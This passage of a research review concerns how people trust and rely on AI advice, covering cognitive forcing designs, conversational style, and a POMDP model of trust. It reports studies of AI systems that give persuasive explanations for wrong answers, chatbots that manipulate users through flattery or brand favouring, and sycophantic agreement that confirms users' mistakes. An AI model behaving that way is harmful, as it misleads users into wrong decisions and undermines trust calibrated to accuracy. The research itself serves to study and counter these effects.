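These conversations also tested whether people can judge an AI by the reasons it gives. If they can, arguments for right answers should persuade them more often than arguments for wrong ones. Jones and colleagues found this difference only among participants who were already very confident in their own answers. The others could not reliably tell good arguments from bad ones, even with several minutes to question the AI.

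People often get these questions wrong, which makes false arguments sound more convincing than they would on easier topics. But people are especially likely to ask for advice on hard questions, where feedback may also be slow or absent.

### Deliberately misleading explanations

Someone could exploit this to get people to accept wrong answers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used a language model to write persuasive explanations for wrong answers, then showed 205 people 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Ten questions came with a right answer from the AI and a valid explanation, and the other 30 with a wrong answer and a misleading explanation. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

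People said they judged by the explanation in about 65% of cases. Average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When people said they used their own knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

This comparison probably makes people look more gullible than they are. Someone who recognises a wrong answer is likely to say they used their own knowledge, which removes them from the first group. Across all trials, people trusted right answers about 0.4 points more than wrong ones.

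The subject and difficulty of the question mattered a great deal:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, all subjects | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

Explanations that cited references and statistics in a neutral tone were among the most effective at maintaining trust in wrong answers. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a medical statistic is real, whereas they can find a faulty step in a proof. This result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources reduce over-reliance, but the results probably differ because participants in Kim and colleagues' study could click on the sources. Citations that readers can't easily check make an answer seem more authoritative without helping readers verify it.

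Fan and colleagues also tracked trust over the 40 questions. It fell from about 4.9 to 4.5, a small drop given that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Their statistical model estimates a decline of 0.005 points per question, or only 0.2 points over the session. The published procedure includes no feedback on the answers, which may explain why people learned so little.

The paper reports that trust fell to about 2.0 after people had detected ten misleading explanations in a row, and rose above 5.8 after ten good ones. This is weak evidence that correct answers repair trust. Fan and colleagues counted a misleading explanation as detected when someone rated their trust from 1 to 3, and as undetected when they rated it from 5 to 7. A person who gives low ratings to everything will therefore produce a long "detected" streak followed by another low rating, even if their trust never changes.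 The streaks of ten good explanations are also puzzling, because each participant saw only ten good explanations, mixed at random among 30 misleading ones, and the chance of all ten appearing in a row is about 1 in 27 million.

A simpler analysis avoids this problem by using whether the previous answer was actually right. This had almost no effect on trust in the next answer (0.01 points), so a single correct answer did not noticeably restore trust when people had no feedback.

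## Does it help to delay the advice or make people decide first?

An explanation can only help someone who thinks about it. When an AI's answer is already on the screen, accepting it takes one click, and many people do so without weighing the reasons. Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think before they can accept the advice. Doctors already use it through checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and requirements to rule out an alternative first.

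### How forcing is meant to work

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, habitual kind and a slow, effortful kind. They argue that people rarely study each piece of advice and instead form a rule of thumb about how competent the AI is. Simply including an explanation can make the AI seem more competent. A forcing design interrupts this habit at the moment of decision.

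Vasconcelos and colleagues see forcing as a change in the effort involved. By their account of checking, someone who has already worked out an answer can easily check the AI by comparing the two. If so, forcing should do little for people who cannot work out a good answer themselves.

Designers have tried several versions:

- The person answers, sees the advice, and can then change the answer. This should stop the advice from anchoring their judgment.
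- The person has to wait for the advice, and may form a guess in the meantime.
- The person sees the advice only after asking for it. This may also avoid the resistance people feel when unrequested advice contradicts them.
- The person receives part of a solution or explanation and has to work out the rest.

Another version shows people the reasons for a recommendation but not the recommendation itself. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) argues that these reasons still concern only the option the system would recommend, so they don't help people compare it with the alternatives.

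### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of giving 199 people online an AI's advice: after they had answered, after a wait, or when they asked for it. Each question showed a photo of a meal. Participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, with about ten options for each choice. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of questions and suggested replacing a different one in the rest.

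Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. With the forcing designs, they answered first, waited 30 seconds or clicked a button to see the same material. Others had no AI. Each person answered 12 scored questions with each of two designs. These are the results for the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
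|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but it recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost to bad advice. People without any AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong.

Forcing also did not make people more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so if $x$ is accuracy when the AI was right, the averages for the forcing designs imply

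$$0.25 \times 27\% + 0.75\,x = 57\%$$

which gives 67%. The same calculation gives 72% for advice shown immediately. Forcing therefore seems to have cost about 5 points whenever the AI was right, which fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' reading that it reduced reliance on good advice too. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would pay off only with an AI that is wrong more than about one time in five. For the complete decision, which required both ingredients to be right, the AI would have to be wrong more than two times in five. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest that forcing everyone to think is a poor idea when the AI is very accurate, unless its mistakes are much more costly than the mistakes people make by ignoring it.

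The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the published figures combine them. The experiment thus gives no separate estimate for answering first, the design that later studies have mostly tested.

### Who likes forcing, and who benefits?

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, but the direct comparison only partly supports this. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust (3.72 compared with 3.91) and in wanting to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78) were not statistically significant. The other evidence is that people who trusted and liked their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could appear with any design, because people who trust an AI more may follow it more.

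The team also split participants by need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. In the half who scored higher, forcing cut over-reliance from 77% to 57%, and trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56. In the other half, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, but the drop was not significant, and trust stayed at 3.93.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. They tested each group separately and found a significant result in only one, which does not show that the groups differ. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose the right ingredient to remove rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% in one and from 9% to 26% in the other.

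### When answering first increased over-reliance

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, isolated the effect of answering first and got the opposite result. They recruited 300 people, and 298 finished. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, using data such as grades, family background and tuition debt. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw its prediction immediately and others had to answer first. About half of each group also saw an explanation.

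People who answered first were more likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong. Answering first was estimated to multiply the odds of this over-reliance by about 1.6, which would raise a 50% rate to 61%. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's answer.

The measure explains only part of the difference from the meal experiment. With only two possible answers, anyone who misjudges a student on their own will agree with an AI that is also wrong. Agreement is much better evidence that someone followed the advice when there are ten ingredients to choose from. But both groups judged the same students, so independent mistakes should not have made the rate higher in one group than in the other. A bigger problem is that the AI was wrong about only four students, the same four for everyone, and the effect might disappear with a different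 four.

Answering before seeing the prediction had no overall effect on reported trust. People who answered first reported higher trust with an explanation than without one (3.34 compared with 3.20 out of 5), while people who saw the prediction immediately reported lower trust with an explanation (3.09 compared with 3.25). Earlier experiments on explanations may therefore disagree partly because only some required people to answer first.

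The study also adds to the evidence that trust and reliance are only loosely related. Reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both how often people agreed with the AI and their switch rate, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation between people in each.

Other comparisons are more favourable to answering first. Spillner and colleagues describe one study in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and another in which answering first improved accuracy. But higher accuracy doesn't prove that people over-relied less, since accuracy also rises when people agree more often with an AI that is more accurate than they are.

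### Does a first answer hold?

A first answer protects people only if they keep it when they should. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Everyone answered alone, then answered again after seeing the AI's suggestion. When people had been right and the AI was wrong, they ended up with a wrong answer in 46% of cases. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 42%. Having answered first, they were still no better at accepting good advice than at accepting bad advice. (The study had no group that skipped the first answer, so it cannot show whether people would otherwise have done even worse.)

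Participants then answered a third time with extra support. Showing them the AI's confidence significantly improved their accuracy, but asking how confident they were did not, and neither did questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect. However, only 18 people tried each kind of support.

People can also hold on to a first answer too firmly. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so confidence probably kept people from accepting good corrections as well as bad ones. Answering first should therefore help most when people's confidence is a good guide to their accuracy.

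The order of information matters even when a question has no correct answer. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of user reviews influenced opinions most when people read the summary before the reviews. When the summary came afterwards, people often did not revise their opinion.

People may hold less firmly to their first answer under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave slightly more weight to their own first assessment than to the AI's, but the AI influenced them more when they had to hurry. A hospital that requires staff to answer first without giving them time to do so could lose much of the benefit.

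### Can people find the error?

Forcing designs have also failed against biased advice. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three of them with 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with help from a biased AI. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the designs reduced the influence of the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking.

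One plausible reason is that the error was hard to see. Anyone who looks carefully at a photo of a meal can notice that the AI missed the rice, but bias may be visible only across many patients, so someone who pauses over a single case may still find the recommendation reasonable. Changing the advice itself may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), biased recommendations swayed both clinicians and non-experts, but descriptive flags left their decisions unbiased.

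Research on partial solutions also suggests that people need a way to find the error. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. A complete path is easy to check, as it was in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes. Hiding part of it makes people think harder by removing information they could use to check it.

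A gentler option is for the AI to respond to the person's own reasoning. *AI Help Me Think but for Myself* compared this with ordinary recommendations in an investment task. People made slightly better decisions when the AI built on their reasoning, but the recommendations took less effort and gave them more new ideas. An AI that builds on someone's reasoning may be less likely to mention an option they never considered.

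### Writing with a language model

People who write with a language model can combine their own text with the AI's. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 employees of a large company who wrote replies to questions about staff benefits and travel rules, based on a reference document. The model suggested a wrong reply in four of the eight tasks, and half of the tasks used a forcing design. One group had to write their own reply first, another had to read the document first, and a third saw highlights on the passages most similar to the suggestion.

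None of the designs significantly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but there was little over-reliance to reduce. People used the model's text in only 13% of tasks where it was wrong, compared with 92% where it was right. They had the document in front of them and instructions to check it, which may have been enough to keep over-reliance low. The small sample could also have hidden a modest benefit.

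Some participants added the AI's wrong text to a correct answer. One reply told an employee that "of course" they could use the company credit card for a personal hotel stay, then said to book with a personal credit card. A switch rate cannot capture these cases, because these participants neither kept their own answer nor replaced it.

Forcing people to examine the AI's plan, rather than its finished text, has had better results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered what-if questions about changing a key step, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. Doing both exercises did not appear to help more than doing one,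 and may have been worse. Participants, however, found the what-if questions more helpful.

In longer conversations, each interruption also competes with the conversation for attention. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes manipulated them, for instance with flattery or by favouring a brand. Without warnings from a separate program that monitored the conversation, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. With 30 people per group, the study can't establish that writing replies made the warnings less effective, but it provides no evidence that it helped.

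### Does the effect fade?

Nobody has properly tested whether forcing keeps working. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly evaluated such designs in single sessions. In the meal experiment, people used each design for only 13 questions, including one for practice.

Both methods will probably become somewhat less effective over time. People who have to answer first can type anything to reach the advice, and people who have to wait can look at their phones. Repeated security warnings lose their effect as people get used to them, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that varying the warnings' appearance slows the decline. People who come to trust the AI also have less reason to put effort into a first answer.

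Forcing people to answer first might even increase their reliance on AI when they no longer have to. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, people who sometimes had to write their own reply first used the AI's text in 61% of the tasks where they did not have to. People in the highlighting group used it in 42% of the tasks where they had no highlights. The team suggests that the first group was making up for the extra work. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09), so the effect still needs to be tested.

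Annoyance could end the benefit sooner than habit does. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants who answered first took an average of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.8 for those who saw the prediction immediately. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate such friction more than consumers, who typically abandon systems that demand mental effort.

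Several teams therefore recommend only sometimes forcing people to think. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes inserting pauses only when the user's trust is high. Ashktorab and colleagues would force people to think when the AI is not very confident, and Spillner and colleagues suggest testing a similar rule. Such a rule would save effort on easy cases, but it would not protect users of a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything.

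## Does the way a conversational system speaks change trust and reliance?

A chatbot can give the same advice as an ordinary decision aid but say much more along with it. A nurse who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job can ask follow-up questions and argue back. The chatbot can be friendly or formal, bring up details it remembers about her, praise her plan, and apologise if she catches a mistake. Any of these could change how much she trusts the chatbot or how readily she follows its advice, even if the advice is no better. Commercial chatbots often do several of these things at once, so researchers build versions that differ in only one or two.

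### Warmth and personal context

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested a warm tone and personal references with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' assessment from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, before making the decision and rating their confidence again.

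All four versions of the assistant had the same arguments. Two were warm, with greetings, emojis and praise for the person's questions, and two were neutral. One of each also explained the arguments with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies.

Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the assistant's competence and their emotional trust, meaning how comfortable they felt relying on it. Neither warmth nor personal context significantly changed either kind of trust. Participants noticed the differences in style, but they rated even the neutral versions fairly warm (4.49 out of 7), so the emojis and praise may have added little.

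The assistant's style affected people's confidence in the experts. The plain, neutral version lowered it the most. Adding only warmth or only personal context weakened this effect by about 7 points, but with both, the assistant was about as persuasive as the plain version.

Decisions hardly differed between the groups. In each group, 38% to 44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, which was 54% to 60% of those who had first approved it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it.

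Trust in the assistant did not detectably change either, so this result does not show trust changing while reliance stayed the same. Confidence in the experts changed, but probably by too little to affect many yes-or-no decisions, since someone whose confidence falls from 70 to 63 may still approve the budget.

Participants who said they were more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it.

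The experiment cannot show how much of the switching the assistant caused, because no group reconsidered the budget without the assistant. It also cannot show over-reliance, because the question had no right answer. Participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly, which may have made them easier to sway.

### Explanations in conversation

A chatbot also lets people ask for the explanation they want. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* ("XAI" means explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether this helps people rely on the right advice. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

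One group saw only the verdict. Another could open five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, such as which facts about the applicant had mattered most. Other groups got the same kinds of explanation from chatbots. One chatbot followed a script and offered buttons, while another used the language model GPT-4 and let people type their own questions.

The last two columns of the table show how often people accepted the AI's corrections and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

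| Explanations | Switch rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 57% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scripted chatbot | 58% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 57% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

All three ways of giving explanations (a dashboard, a scripted chatbot and a GPT-4 chatbot) made people switch to the AI's answer more often and give up more right answers. Switch rates were almost identical across the three, but people with the GPT-4 chatbot kept their right answers significantly less often than people with the dashboard. The scripted chatbot was not significantly worse than the dashboard on this measure, so the extra over-reliance may come from a language model's fluent answers rather than from conversation itself.

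He and colleagues suggest that these answers gave people the illusion of understanding the AI. In support of this, people who used the GPT-4 chatbot were the worst at identifying which facts the AI had used, even though they spent the longest on the study (62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for people who used the dashboard).

Trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chatbots on any scale, despite the claim in the paper's summary that conversation raised trust. People with the GPT-4 chatbot tended to report slightly less trust than the other groups that received explanations. A designer who checked only the trust scores would have missed the increase in over-reliance.

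A fifth group used a scripted chatbot that steered them towards the facts they had called important in their first answer. This was meant to make them reconsider their reasoning, but it did not significantly change trust or reliance compared with the ordinary script.

The self-reliance figures are rough because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applications, so each person's score depends on at most three decisions. The GPT-4 chatbot was also a follow-up that He and colleagues had not preregistered.

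### Agreement and flattery

Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them even when the users are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Unlike a warm tone, sycophancy can change the advice users get.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People with the endorsing chatbot rated its competence and reliability 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Afterwards, they were more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

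In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. A friendly tone did not change how much the reply influenced their judgment. Telling them that the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not change its influence either, but it did lower their trust. On a seven-point scale, they rated the integrity of a supposed human adviser about one point higher than that of an AI for the same reply. These results support the idea that trust can change without a matching change in influence better than the flood-barrier study does.

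The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they cannot show whether endorsement raised trust or disapproval lowered it. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, with a second step to remove any praise left in its replies. In the paper's longest study, 1,364 US adults were assigned to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

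The measure closest to willingness to return was how inclined people were to seek advice from the chatbot rather than from friends and family. People who used the agreeing chatbot still slightly preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than people who used the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted throughout the study. People also felt increasingly understood by the agreeing chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

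In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without being told how they differed. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeing one. These people were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People therefore seem to be drawn to an agreeing chatbot even over a neutral one, although the effect in the three-week study was small.

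Making an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable may not increase users' trust in it. In a study by Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same language model. One question was whether a four-day working week should become standard. The table shows the available trust ratings for two of the versions and the results of a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards a wrong answer.

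| Version | Trust (out of 5) | Right answers after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 3.73 | 81.9% |
| Default | 4.26 | 59.6% |
| Told to be mildly agreeable | Not significantly different from default | 44.7% |
| Told to be strongly agreeable | Not significantly different from default | 8.7% |

People trusted the default version more than the accurate one, even though the default gave in to pressure far more often. Well-calibrated users would have trusted the accurate version more, but participants had no chance to notice the difference in accuracy because they were discussing matters of opinion. The instructions may also have made the accurate version sound colder, so people could have rated it lower for its tone rather than its disagreement.

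Higher trust did not make the default version more influential. People changed their opinion in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions either.

Flattery can also make people suspicious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. When the chatbot complimented them, moving towards their opinion made it seem less authentic and lowered their trust, but it had the opposite effect when the chatbot's tone was neutral. Removing the compliments from a sycophantic chatbot could therefore make the problem worse, because users would lose a clue that it was only agreeing with them.

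Users often don't notice when a chatbot confirms their mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. With the agreeing chatbot, the students over-relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions, compared with 3% with the other, and did significantly worse on the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

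The sample was small, and the contrast was probably sharper than in ordinary use, because Bo and colleagues gave the system the solutions so that it could identify each misconception. Still, the study shows that trust ratings can be a very poor warning of a chatbot's errors, since people with a misconception can't easily tell that a chatbot is wrong when it agrees with them.

Public comments may not give much warning either. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote online about ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 1.3% of discussions mentioned a loss of trust, while about 10% were positive. People who didn't notice the flattery would not have posted about it, so these figures don't measure how common either reaction is among users overall.

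### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

An error usually lowers trust more than a success raises it, so what a system says after an error could matter a lot. Researchers call attempts to recover the lost trust "trust repair", and most of the evidence on it comes from studies of robots.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples of what a robot might say after a wrong delivery:

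- **Explanation:** "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery."
- **Apology and promise:** "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again."
- **Denial:** "I didn't make a mistake."

These categories overlap. One of the study's longer explanations is that a camera was smudged and a member of staff has cleaned it, "so this won't happen again", which is also a promise. If this message restored more trust than an apology alone, the reason could be the explanation, the promise or the news of the repair.

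*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the usual theory, in which apologies repair trust by encouraging forgiveness and explanations do so by informing people. Learning that staff have cleaned a robot's camera gives people good reason to expect fewer errors. An apology alone gives them no such reason, so if it raises trust in a robot that is just as likely to fail again, it may leave that trust less well calibrated to the robot's reliability.

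Experiments on all four strategies have had mixed results. Apologies can help when people attribute the error to a lack of competence, according to research cited in *When Robots Say No* (2025). *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies that accept blame can restore more trust than denials, and that a denial is sometimes worse than saying nothing.

Detailed explanations seem to work better than a general admission that something went wrong. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) lists an explanation combined with an apology among the most effective strategies. However, the review *AI Apology* (2024) found some evidence that explanations help, but no consensus. In one study it covers, apologies with an explanation seemed less likely to come across as deceitful, but the difference was not statistically significant.

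How well an explanation repairs trust also depends on the cause it gives. In a navigation experiment described in *When Robots Say No*, explanations that blamed outside factors repaired trust best, and those that blamed a lack of integrity repaired it least. Designers who chose explanations only by how much trust they restored would have a reason to make robots blame outside factors, even when that was false.

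Promises are risky because the robot may fail again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites an experiment in which trust fell further after a broken promise than when the robot had said nothing about its first failure. Trying to fix the error may be safer, since the same paper reports that people trusted a robot more when it tried, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing.

The timing of an attempt to repair trust can affect behaviour as well as trust ratings. *When Robots Say No* describes a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building when it tried to repair their trust after an error than when it did so during the emergency.

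Attempts to repair trust have not worked well when errors continue. In experiments by Esterwood and Robert, also described in *When Robots Say No*, none of the four repair strategies returned trust to its original level after repeated errors, though people may not have had time to regain trust between errors. *WSM-Aware HRI* similarly reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring belief in a robot's ability and integrity as errors accumulate.

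## How can the form of assistance be modelled as an action that changes trust?

A robot that has just made a mistake can apologise, explain or carry on as before. The best response, and the best amount of evidence to show with the next recommendation, may depend on how much the person trusts the robot at that moment. To make these choices, a system needs to estimate the person's current trust and predict how each option would change it. The Beta model described earlier estimates trust but has no term for the form of assistance, so it cannot compare the options.

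A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can do both. It is a general model for choosing actions over time when part of the situation is hidden. Engineers often use POMDPs for robots whose position is uncertain. The position is a hidden state, which the robot has to infer from its sensor readings. After each move, the robot updates its estimate and chooses the next move. In their armour experiment, Akash and colleagues use the same mathematics with a person's trust as the hidden state.

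### The parts of the model

| Part | What it represents | In the armour task |
|---|---|---|
| States | What the system would like to know but cannot see | The person's trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Actions | What happens to the person on each trial | The recommendation, whether the last recommendation was right, and the type of report (short, middle or full) |
| Observations | What the system can see | Whether the person follows the recommendation, and how long they take to respond |
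| Transition probabilities, $T$ | How likely each action is to move the person from one state to another | For example, the chance that a full report turns high trust into low trust |
| Observation probabilities, $E$ | How likely each response is in each state | For example, the chance that someone with high trust follows the recommendation |
| Rewards | How good or bad each outcome is | The seconds that the person loses |
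| Discount factor | How much later outcomes count | The 15th building counts about 37% as much as the first |

The model's action has three parts, which are the robot's recommendation, whether its last recommendation was right, and its transparency, meaning the type of report it gives. The robot controls only its transparency, so "action" is a misleading name for the other two parts. It recommends whatever its sensors indicate, and it cannot change whether its last recommendation was right. Two possible recommendations and two kinds of last experience make four contexts, and in each the robot can choose one of three reports. The model includes the context because it also affects trust, and because the same report may have a different effect after an error than after a success.

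"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the latest action. To keep the model small, Akash and colleagues also assume that trust affects only whether the person follows the recommendation, that workload affects only how long they take, and that trust and workload don't affect each other. Tracking the two separately requires 48 independent transition probabilities, compared with 144 for tracking them together.

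### Estimating the model from behaviour

To estimate these probabilities, Akash and colleagues had 221 people complete the armour task online. After six practice trials, each person went on three missions of 15 buildings. The type of report changed only between missions, which came in random order. The robot was right 70% of the time, and its errors were equally likely to be false alarms or misses. Participants did not know how often it failed. The team excluded 25 people who had taken more than about 40 seconds over any response, since they had probably stopped paying attention, which left 196 people and 588 missions.

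Trust is estimated from people's recorded behaviour, without asking them how much they trusted the robot. The fitting procedure searches for two hidden states, and the probabilities of moving between them, that make this behaviour as likely as possible. The state in which people usually follow the robot is labelled "high trust".

| | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the recommendation | 0.3% | 97.9% |
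| Refuses it | 99.7% | 2.1% |

The estimated chance that someone started a mission with high trust was 87%. Akash and colleagues see this as a sign that people now tend to trust automated systems before experience with them.

The effect of each report depended on the context, and more information did not always increase trust. In three of the four contexts, the full report was the most likely to turn high trust into low trust, and the short report was the least likely to turn low trust into high trust. The exception to both patterns was when the robot recommended heavy armour after an error. The short report was also sometimes the best at keeping trust high, for example when the robot recommended light armour after a correct recommendation.

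The full report probably lowered trust for a good reason, since the robot was wrong in 30% of buildings and the thermal images gave people a chance to notice its mistakes. When someone looks at the images and refuses a bad recommendation, the model records a fall in trust.

The type of report also affected workload. A high workload was most likely to stay high with the full report. It was more likely to fall with the middle report than with the short one, perhaps because the short report gave only a verdict and left people unsure what to do.

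### Inferring trust from one response

During a mission, the system keeps a running estimate called a belief, written $b(s)$, which is the probability that the person is in state $s$. After taking action $a$ and seeing response $o$, it calculates a new belief for each possible state $s'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{E(o\mid s')\,\sum_{s} T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} E(o\mid s'')\,\sum_{s} T(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

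The sum in the numerator is the predicted probability that the person is in a given state after the action. Multiplying by $E$ gives more weight to states that make the observed response more likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that the system predicts an 87% chance of high trust, and the person then refuses the recommendation. The new probability of high trust is

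$$\frac{0.021 \times 0.87}{0.021 \times 0.87 + 0.997 \times 0.13} \approx 0.13$$

One refusal has cut the estimate from 0.87 to 0.13. If the person had followed the recommendation, the estimate would have risen above 0.99. It therefore mostly reflects the person's latest action. The main exception is when the estimate was already close to 1, since a refusal lowers 0.99 only to 0.68.

As a result, the model retains little of a person's history and treats someone who has followed the robot 14 times in a row almost the same as someone who has followed it once. Unlike the Beta model, the POMDP cannot represent trust that settles as someone gains experience.

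The model also does not distinguish trust from caution. Someone who ignores the robot and wears heavy armour in every building will appear to follow every recommendation of heavy armour and refuse every recommendation of light armour. The estimate of their trust will therefore rise and fall from building to building, even though their opinion of the robot never changes. Such behaviour may partly explain why the estimated probability of moving to high trust was above 91% when the robot recommended heavy armour. Akash and colleagues describe this result as over-trust in low-risk situations and link it to participants' caution, but participants who chose heavy armour because they feared gunmen did not necessarily trust the robot.

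Response times give weaker evidence about workload. The estimated average response time is 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload, but the two ranges overlap. Based on the published curves, a response after 3 seconds is about 30 times as likely under high workload, while a response after 1 second is only 1.6 times as likely under low workload. After a quick response, the estimate of workload therefore changes more gradually than the estimate of trust. A slow response to a full report may only mean that the person was looking at the images.

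### Why higher trust is not the goal

The system also needs to know which outcomes are better. It could treat high trust as good in itself, but in this task that would often cost people time. By the earlier calculation, blindly following a recommendation of light armour costs an average of 9 seconds, while refusing it costs 7. When the robot recommends heavy armour, following costs 7 seconds and refusing costs an average of 17. Combining these figures with the chance of following in each state gives the expected cost of each level of trust:

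| Recommendation | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9.0 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7.2 seconds | 17.0 seconds |

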